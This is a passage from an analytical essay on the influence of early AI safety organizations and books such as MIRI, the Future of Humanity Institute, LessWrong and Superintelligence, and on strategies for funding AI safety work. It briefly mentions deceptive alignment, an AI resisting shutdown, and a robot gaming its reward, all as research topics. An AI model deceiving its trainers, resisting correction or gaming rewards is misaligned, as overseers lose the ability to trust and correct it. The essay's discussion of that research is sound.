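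Altman and Musk both had reasons besides the book to be thinking about AI, so it is unclear whether the book led to OpenAI. Hagey describes conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. Musk had his own ties to the field and was an adviser to the Cambridge centre by early 2015. The book may have made them more worried, or given them a respectable way to explain a worry they already had.

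Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute is easier to connect with Bostrom's book. Musk gave the money within months of praising the book, and it paid for the kind of research Bostrom had called for. Ough describes it as the first major funding for AI safety. But when Musk explained the gift, he pointed to the researchers at the Puerto Rico conference, so the book was at most one of several causes.

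The best evidence of the book's influence among AI researchers is Karnofsky's surprise at its favorable reception. He had expected the opposite, so he had less reason to exaggerate than Bostrom's friends did. But the book did not introduce the subject to Stuart Russell, its most important academic supporter. According to Sandberg, Russell had already given the main address at an AI conference that Bostrom's institute hosted in September 2013.

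*Superintelligence* succeeded where MIRI's similar warnings had not, but by 2014 an Oxford professor was making the argument and deep learning had begun to produce striking results. It is impossible to tell how much each of these changes contributed. Researchers would probably have taken AI risk more seriously within a few years anyway, as the systems improved, but without a standard book to argue about.

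The book also brought in newcomers. Someone handed a copy to Marius Hobbhahn in his first week at university in 2015. In 2023 he founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn named people, personal grants and MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, but did not mention the book. He said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

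### From LessWrong to the laboratories

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong at 14 after reading Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, read both LessWrong and the fan fiction in high school. If the fan fiction contributed to these two careers, it was among the more productive things anyone connected with the Singularity Institute wrote.

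Their accounts also show how much else had to happen. Nanda went on to a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a careers call with 80,000 Hours and three research internships. He had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. One of the internships was at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he remembers his work there as "kind of useless", though the year as a whole convinced him he could have a career in AI safety.

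Kidd did not expect advanced AI soon until he encountered the idea again around 2020, through effective altruism. He ranks the fan fiction fourth among seven influences, behind his university group, Ord's *The Precipice* and a workshop. Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard and later joined OpenAI's alignment staff.

Bergal chose these people because they had done well, so they are not a representative sample of LessWrong readers. Many thousands of people have read the site without ever working on AI.

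The 2020 survey partly tests whether such people would have found the field anyway. Thirteen of the 217 respondents said they came across two sources of these ideas separately, often LessWrong and effective altruism, and only later learned that the two were connected. Losing one source would probably not have kept those people out. Rose thinks the true number was much higher, because the survey did not ask about it. LessWrong was therefore one of several ways into the field by the late 2010s, but it was probably harder to replace around 2010, when there were few others.

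### Agent foundations and present research

MIRI's mathematical papers had less visible influence. They were the most clearly planned of the outputs discussed here, and MIRI spent much of its money on them between 2013 and 2017.

From its publication in 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* competed with MIRI's agent foundations research. Its authors included all four technical advisors from Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI that year. The paper focused on problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems, such as a robot finding a way to collect its reward without doing its job. Roytburg and Miller describe today's work on alignment, interpretability and control as having grown out of this agenda, and their account gives agent foundations no role.

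Some of MIRI's concepts have remained more influential than its theorems. Researchers still use "corrigibility", a term from a 2015 paper by MIRI staff and colleagues, to mean an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Naming the problem did not show how to build such a system, and people running AI systems would have encountered it anyway. But an early name and a clear statement of the problem may have saved later researchers some time.

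MIRI's clearest link to current research is its 2019 machine learning paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training because it is pursuing some other goal. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, mentored Hobbhahn at MATS. While there, Hobbhahn decided that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem in the field and that nobody was testing for it, so he started Apollo.

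Other people had worried about deceptive machines for years, including Yudkowsky in 2003, so someone would probably have described the problem eventually. But few of the early organizations' papers can be linked this directly to a later group's choice of what to study.

### Did they help or do harm?

These groups may have had considerable influence without making the world safer. The people who helped the field grow are mostly confident that the effect was good. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the growth to language models, but argues that the field would have been much smaller without deliberate recruitment. It cites Open Philanthropy's finding that about 60% of the people surveyed in 2023 named a specific field-building project among their main influences.

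That figure is limited evidence because everyone in the survey was already in the field or close to it. Open Philanthropy was also funding the projects itself, and most of them were newer than the organizations here. There is also good evidence that interest would have grown anyway. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and quotes the researcher Naomi Saphra calling safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

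The early groups therefore probably started the field some years earlier than it would otherwise have begun. Those years had some value because, when language models arrived, a few hundred people had already thought about the problem and some funders knew them.

A reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* took the opposing view, writing that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to build up work on existential risk. If those companies count, the reader argued, such efforts have probably been "strongly net negative to date". Hagey's title contains a similar claim about Thiel and Yudkowsky, but doesn't say the result was bad.

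Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the benefits have to be counted as broadly as the harms. The same efforts produced a community with a long public record of worrying about AI, which people now turn to for advice. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, though he found it plausible that the net effect was negative. Bergal agreed with much of this, doubted that the acceleration had been large, and argued that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks "more blindly".

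Safety research can also speed up AI development. After working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Ough notes that every major language model now depends on it. The method made models better at following instructions, and so more useful as products. Another commenter worried that each such improvement in control encourages companies to deploy more powerful systems before anyone knows whether the control will last.

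A supporter of MATS used invented numbers to answer a related worry, that training programs supply the AI companies with staff. In the example, 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. A program that adds 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS's real record is much better than an even split, with about eight former participants in safety jobs for every one in a job advancing AI. But this argument holds only if the ratio is what matters. If safety researchers mainly need more time, adding 500 people to capabilities work does harm even though the ratio improves.

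The case that these organizations sped up AI development is strongest for DeepMind, where witnesses describe a specific introduction that led to an investment, and weaker for the industry as a whole. The 2012 result that persuaded most researchers to take deep learning seriously came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, which did not depend on any of these organizations, and Google had started its own deep learning project in 2011. Large companies would have competed to develop AI without DeepMind, though perhaps later and with less talk of general intelligence.

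Each side seems to describe a real effect. They disagree about whether a few years' head start for safety research was worth more than an extra year or two before powerful AI. The answer depends on how much the research from those years eventually helps, which surveys and citation counts can't measure.

### Planned and unplanned influence

The table sorts nine outputs by whether the organization had planned them, and for what.

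| Output | Earlier plan | Main sign of influence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | A book on existential risk | Brought people into the field; quoted by a prime minister | Planned |
| CFAR | A separate organization to teach rationality | Strong on some measures in the 2020 survey | Planned |
| Agent foundations papers | A mathematical theory of safe AI | Some lasting concepts; little use in present systems | Planned |
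| Singularity Summit | A public conference | Helped DeepMind to meet its first investor | Planned for another purpose |
| Yudkowsky's essays on rationality | A book to attract programmers for a seed AI | Brought people into safety research | Planned for another purpose |
| *Superintelligence* | One chapter of a broader book | Attention from founders, donors and researchers | Planned for another purpose |
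| LessWrong | None before 2009 | Brought people into laboratories and safety groups | Unplanned |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | None | Led readers to LessWrong | Unplanned |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | None made public | Helped to inspire Apollo Research | Unplanned |

Only three of the nine outputs were planned for roughly the purpose they served, and one of those, the agent foundations papers, has had little effect on how anyone builds AI. Someone grading the outputs against the plans would have given MIRI full credit for an overview of its research agenda, Bostrom at most half credit for *Superintelligence*, and the Singularity Institute no credit for LessWrong.

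These nine outputs are on the list because people still talk about them, and nobody has counted the side projects that had no influence, so the list doesn't show that unplanned work is better. GCRI's outreach on nuclear war in 2022 was also unplanned, and it has no known effect on policy. To compare planned and unplanned work fairly, an evaluator would need a list of everything the organizations tried, including little-read blog posts and unused papers.

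Six of the nine influential outputs were books, essays, stories, a website or a conference that people outside the organization could enjoy without already sharing its concerns. That may be the main reason they spread, whether or not anyone had planned them. The pattern may also come from the evidence, because surveys of how people entered a field favor what they read first over technical results they came to rely on later.

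A completion rate is still useful for judging how far to believe an organization that says it will publish a report or hire a researcher. But an evaluator who looked only at that rate would have missed most of what the Singularity Institute did that still matters.

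## What the records imply for funding today

The early organizations' records could justify at least four ways of funding AI safety. A donor can pay only when an organization meets its milestones, fund capable people and expect them to replace their plans, spread money over many projects that are each unlikely to succeed, or pay for work after it has proved useful.

The choice now involves far more money than it did in 2011. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

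### Paying against milestones

Donors can check whether a promised paper has appeared, even though most can't judge whether it lowered the risk from AI. If the Singularity Institute's donors had held back half their money in 2010 until the promised papers appeared, they would have learned within a year that the institute's schedule was unrealistic. Milestones can also reveal a muddled plan. One experienced grantmaker has found that groups without clear, realistic goals are often confused about what they are trying to achieve.

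A recent GiveWell decision shows this approach working well. GiveWell had funded a charity's chlorine dispensers for disinfecting drinking water. A study in Kenya suggested that far fewer people were using the dispensers than the charity's routine monitoring indicated, so GiveWell and the charity commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell found about a third as many users as it had estimated, and did not renew the funding.

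AI safety funders rarely have a measure as closely tied to their final aim as the number of people drinking treated water. They mostly have to rely on promises that the organizations chose themselves. The early groups kept about four-fifths of their promises to hold events, run websites or start organizations, but none of the five that required a discovery. Paying these groups strictly by milestone would have encouraged them to hold more conferences and attempt fewer hard problems.

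A deadline can also come too soon. Open Philanthropy funded a program that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018) reports that the program helped 58, and that Open Philanthropy declined to renew the grant largely for this reason. Two of the participating farms later secured 59 visas for Haitian workers without the grant.

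### Paying for people and judgment

Sandberg drew a different lesson from the Future of Humanity Institute's 19 years. He thinks long-term money with fewer restrictions on topic is worth more than a larger sum. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supports this view, since no funder had asked for it and it took him five years to write.

The institute combined this freedom with strict selection. It hired researchers on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. A funder copying the model would need an institute willing to let most of its researchers' contracts end. Sandberg also warns that an organization can lose its mission and keep using resources that others could use better, a risk that long grants with few conditions increase.

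MIRI made a similar case for flexible support when it sought $6 million in late 2025. A reader of the appeal asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and what each had cost. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. He said donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

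Sabien considered the agent foundations research and the 2025 book clear successes. An ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but Sabien still thought it had been the right bet. The reader was not satisfied, and wrote that many other charities change projects often and still have to tell donors which projects succeeded, how they know, and which failures were reasonable at the time.

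The reader had a point, because almost any failure can be called a good bet afterward. But Sabien also said that MIRI's staff were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of working. MIRI could publish those estimates before each project and the results afterward, identifying sensitive projects only by number. Donors could then compare the estimates with the results, and MIRI could still change its plans.

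MIRI did not need to do this to raise the money. MIRI says the fundraiser and the large gifts that followed roughly tripled its reserves.

### Paying for long shots

In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defended "hits-based giving", which includes making grants that are more than 90% likely to fail. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he would consider them equally good.

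Karnofsky thought the riskier kind of funding would often turn out better. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research in poor countries that helped start the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. He acknowledged that he might be remembering the successes and missing the failures, but doubted there had been very many comparable attempts.

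Karnofsky also accepted that a funder looking for hits must sometimes act without strong evidence, side with a minority of experts, and support its staff's friends, because the people who share its values may have the best ideas. To an outsider, such a funder can look just like one that is overconfident and favors its friends. He wanted staff to disclose these relationships and look hard for counterarguments, but outsiders can't easily see how well they do this.

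The remaining option is to judge a funder by the results of its whole portfolio, which requires many grants. If each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, ten grants will produce no hits 35% of the time, even if the funder chose well. It takes 29 grants to bring the chance of no hits below 5%, or 149 if each grant has only a 2% chance. Five early AI safety organizations are too few to show whether backing such groups was a good policy.

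### Ten imaginary grants

At an event recorded by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky also described the approach as ten big bets, of which nine fail and one goes so well that the total return is good. In the table's example, each grant costs $100,000 and the values add up to 100 units.

| Grant | Promises kept | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Annual conference | 100% | 2 |
| Website | 95% | 2 |
| Training course | 90% | 2 |
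| Policy briefings | 85% | 2 |
| Survey of researchers | 80% | 2 |
| Public lectures | 70% | 2 |
| Software tool | 45% | 2 |
| Forecasting study | 40% | 2 |
| Mathematical papers | 30% | 2 |
| Book, dropped for a different book | 15% | 82 |

The average completion rate is 65%, the same as for the early organizations' real plans. If every grantee asked for a second grant and those that got one repeated their first results, a funder that renewed the six with the highest completion rates would get 12% of the value for 60% of the money.

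The example is extreme because the big success has the worst completion rate. A funder usually has to decide before anyone knows which grant will succeed, so it matters whether success is more likely among grantees that complete what they planned. The next table applies the same renewal rule under four assumptions. "Good" grants are the six with the best completion rates, and "poor" grants are the other four.

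| What the value depends on | Average share of value for 60% of the money |
|---|---|
| Promises kept, as when charities deliver bed nets | 80% |
| One big success, twice as likely for a good grant as for a poor one | 72% |
| One big success, equally likely for any grant | 60% |
| One big success, twice as likely for a poor grant as for a good one | 46% |

In the second row, each good grant is twice as likely as each poor grant to be the success, so the success is a poor grant a quarter of the time. The funder gets 92 units if it renewed the success and 12 if it did not, for an average of 72.

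Completion rates therefore help funders when the planned work is what they value, or when people who finish their plans are also more likely to do something important. They don't help funders find big successes if those are unrelated to reliability, and they lead funders to worse choices if the people who make discoveries are the ones who abandon their plans.

Stopping a grant halfway is harder to justify than declining to renew it. Suppose the funder has already paid half of each grant and an unfinished project is worth nothing. Cutting off the four poor grants then saves only 20% of the total cost. This is worthwhile only if there is less than a 15% chance that one of the four is the big success.

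The early records don't show which row applies to AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute kept nearly all its promises from 2017, including Ord's influential book *The Precipice*. The Singularity Institute kept few of its promises from 2001 but later created LessWrong.

### An estimate from June 2011

A funder looking for hits also has to estimate how valuable a success would be. An early attempt appears in the June 2011 discussion in which Shulman explained the Singularity Institute's missing papers. Its author had spent an evening with others at the institute's Minicamp comparing ways to reduce the risk from AI, and estimated that money spent on safety papers would save "a little over two" lives per dollar.

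The estimate assumed that advanced AI, if built, would come from a key insight by one researcher, chosen at random, and that humanity would survive only if that researcher took safety seriously. It put the risk from AI at 10% and assumed that 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade 30% of researchers. Each paper would cost $100,000, about the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year.

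On these figures, the papers would cost $10 million and reduce the risk by 30% of 10%, or three percentage points. With about 7 billion people alive, that would save an expected 210 million lives, or 21 per dollar. The author calculated the reduction in risk per dollar correctly, but was off by a factor of ten when converting it into lives.

The assumed cost was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants came to $6.7 million, and it had listed 43 publications from them by late 2016, or about $156,000 per publication. More publications may have followed, but the researchers would have written some of the total without the grants.

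The assumption about persuasion was less accurate. The field passed 100 papers long ago, yet by Silva's count safety made up only 6.4% of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2025. Researchers can take safety seriously while working on something else, so the share who take it seriously could be 30% or more. But papers probably weren't the main reason they do. Leading researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in January 2015, before the institute's grants had produced any papers, and by then *Superintelligence* had already drawn attention to the subject. Since then, the rapid progress of AI has probably persuaded more people than the papers or the book.

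The idea that one researcher could decide the outcome looks even weaker. Large companies now build the most advanced systems, and some of their founders, including Musk and Altman at OpenAI, were worried about the danger from the start. Under the 2011 assumptions, a developer who took the danger seriously would be enough to save everyone, but concerned founders have also competed to build more powerful systems.

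The author was suspicious of such a large result and listed some factors it left out, including the possibility that researchers would become more careful without any help. The author thought missing factors would have to shrink the result at least a thousandfold before the papers stopped being an extraordinary bargain. With the arithmetic corrected, they would have to shrink it at least ten thousandfold. The mistake made no practical difference, because giving would be worthwhile at either 2 or 21 lives per dollar. For the same reason, the estimate could not help a donor choose between two AI safety projects.

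### Paying afterward

Useful work is easier to recognize than to predict, so a donor could wait and reward work that has already helped, which is called retroactive funding. The chapter that Bostrom expanded into a book and Yudkowsky's unplanned website would both have qualified, and nobody would have gained from writing an overconfident proposal.

But people need money while they work. One answer is an "impact market", in which investors pay for a project and receive shares in any later reward. Suppose a project needs $50,000, and an investor sees a 10% chance that a donor will eventually pay $1 million for the results. The shares are worth $100,000 on average, so the investor might buy them. If the project fails, the investor loses the money and the donor pays nothing. The wiki article *Long-Term Future Fund* quotes a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten about a plan to offer shares in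 projects that had not received grants.

This arrangement could encourage dangerous projects. Investors lose only their stake, however much damage a project does, so a project that might greatly help or greatly harm looks as attractive to them as one that can only help. This is a serious flaw for AI safety research, where the same work can make systems both safer and more powerful.

Retroactive donors would also have to divide the credit. If anyone wanted to reward the founding of DeepMind, the Singularity Institute, Peter Thiel and DeepMind's founders could each claim a share. Investors would have to trust that a donor would still pay many years later. A modest version, in which a funder bases people's next grant partly on what they have already done, seems more practical. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was partly for past work.

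### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund gave mostly small, speculative grants from 2017 to 2026, many of them for work on AI. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed two of its early rounds about two years later.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
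| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and they received 41% of the money. If the six grants with little information all went well, 74% of the grants would have met or exceeded expectations. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40% and found it disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

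Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For the rest, Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two forums, and at first took a lack of results as a sign of failure. Later inquiries showed that some of the grantees without results had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Two grants that Sempere described in detail show that a good rating did not settle how much impact a grant had. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but wrote that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which was still uncertain. A community center in Moscow received $50,000, survived and became financially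 independent. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected, although the case for its impact had changed little in three years.

The ratings compare each grant with expectations, so they can't show whether any grant had an exceptionally large impact. If one of the six best grants eventually matters more than all the others together, the overall success rate will hardly matter. A fund could also meet expectations on every grant without producing anything important.

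Sempere found that people who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This makes the second row of the renewal table more plausible, although having experience is different from keeping promises. Funders who rely on experience will also favor people who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show.

EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records $875,150 for 21 grantees. Much of that money came from an unexpected donation of about $715,000, which led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks. The extra money may have led the fund to accept some weaker proposals, but reopening applications also gave more people a chance to apply.

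In July 2022 EA Funds, the organization that ran the fund, approved $100,000 for a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants* looked into this one grant and found no mention of the game online. A fund manager replied that such speculative publicity projects had rarely worked, and that the fund had approved this one when money was plentiful and its standards were lower. The manager agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations, and said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results.

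A hits-based funder should expect some grants to fail, as the game did. The lack of a public record is a bigger problem, because donors can't tell how many similar grants failed. In *What processes do you have for monitoring the outcome/impact of grants?*, a manager at a related fund admitted feeling "vaguely guilty" about not writing down signs of success in advance. The manager found them hard to define and preferred to recognize success afterward, which makes it easy to judge one's own past decisions generously.

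The fund closed in 2026 after making more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF*, its managers explained that they were stepping back and that donors had trusted them personally to spend the money as intended. Sempere's review had covered fewer than 3% of the grants.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quarterly reports with an assessment of impact, the first before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge the fund by them.

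### What large funders check and publish

Open Philanthropy originally expected to publish a detailed review of each grant, as it did for its contribution to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. By 2018 it had changed its mind. Davis explained that a funder usually learns little when a long-shot grant fails, because failure was always likely. Grantees in research and advocacy also often do roughly what they said they would without achieving the hoped-for effect.

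According to its *Grantmaking Process*, Coefficient Giving does not require formal reports from grantees by default. For most grants, the staff member responsible asks for an update about every six months. If a grantee wants more money, Coefficient looks at the grantee's progress and investigates the case for another grant.

Open Philanthropy staff also often make predictions before a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of being 70% confident that a grantee will reach its first milestone within a year. Predictions like this suit risky grants better than promises do. If staff give ten milestones a 70% chance, about seven should happen, so three failures are no reason for blame. But Open Philanthropy warned that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and that the scored predictions might not be typical of the rest.

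The results Coefficient Giving publishes are often a selection of successes. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) is one example, although it is not about AI. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) includes a better-documented case. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, the training program for safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

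Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025. The growth is still impressive, but a list of successes can't show how many other student projects received similar grants and disappeared. Someone checking milestones in 2019 would have found a small course and little evidence that it would outgrow the others.

Longview advises donors and runs its own funds. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 and supported over 50 projects across its funds and advisory work. These figures don't measure what the money achieved.

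In a June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, GiveWell acknowledged that it had not always reviewed past grants as well as it should have. It now compares the costs and results of selected programs with its original expectations, as it did with the chlorine dispensers. GiveWell's work is easier to measure than AI safety, so an AI safety funder could more easily copy its practice of publishing disappointing results than its measurements.

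Coefficient has a practical reason to spend less time reviewing old grants, since that takes time from making new ones. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. But a simple review need not take long. One reader suggested sorting a batch of past high-risk grants into failures, probable failures, grants with some benefit and major successes. A random sample of 100 would show more than a list of the best, especially if someone outside the organization did the sorting.

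### When benefits take a decade

Many of the early successes took years. Yudkowsky's book on rationality came out twelve years after he announced it. Marius Hobbhahn received *Superintelligence* in 2015 and founded Apollo Research in 2023. Coefficient now thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, which might leave too little time for similar investments to pay off.

Slow projects can be worth funding even if transformative AI might arrive soon, because their benefits can be much larger. Suppose a slow project would be worth 100 units after ten years and a quick one 30 units after two, but neither is worth anything if transformative AI arrives first. If there is a 10% chance of that within two years, the quick project is worth 27 units on average. The slow one is worth more as long as the chance of transformative AI within ten years is below 73%. The quick project is therefore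 the better choice only for a funder who is fairly confident that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.

Short timelines also make milestones a few months away more useful, because a funder may not have time to wait for better evidence. They make retroactive funding less attractive, because the reward might come too late to pay for anything useful. Long-term support for an institute still makes sense if its staff can turn quickly to urgent problems, as GCRI's did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

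Coefficient Giving has responded partly by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. An ordinary investigation takes one to three months, so this may have saved up to 11 weeks. That matters if the institute can start work at once, but it is little compared with the two or three years the Cambridge centre took to assemble a team.

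Expanding an existing group avoids some of that delay. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which already had staff and a research program. Coefficient has also set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams cover a range of possible dates. The Transformative AI Fund's plan is slower. It wants to start new organizations now so that they will be ready for a large increase in donations, though it too cites the argument that the next 12 to 18 months matter most.

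AI might also speed up slow work. Berger quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider's remark that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten, and wonders whether this will stay true as AI speeds up. If AI systems do much of the research, a project like Bostrom's might take months instead of five years. But some of the early organizations' slowest tasks were persuading governments, training new leaders and earning the trust of other researchers, and these may be harder to speed up.
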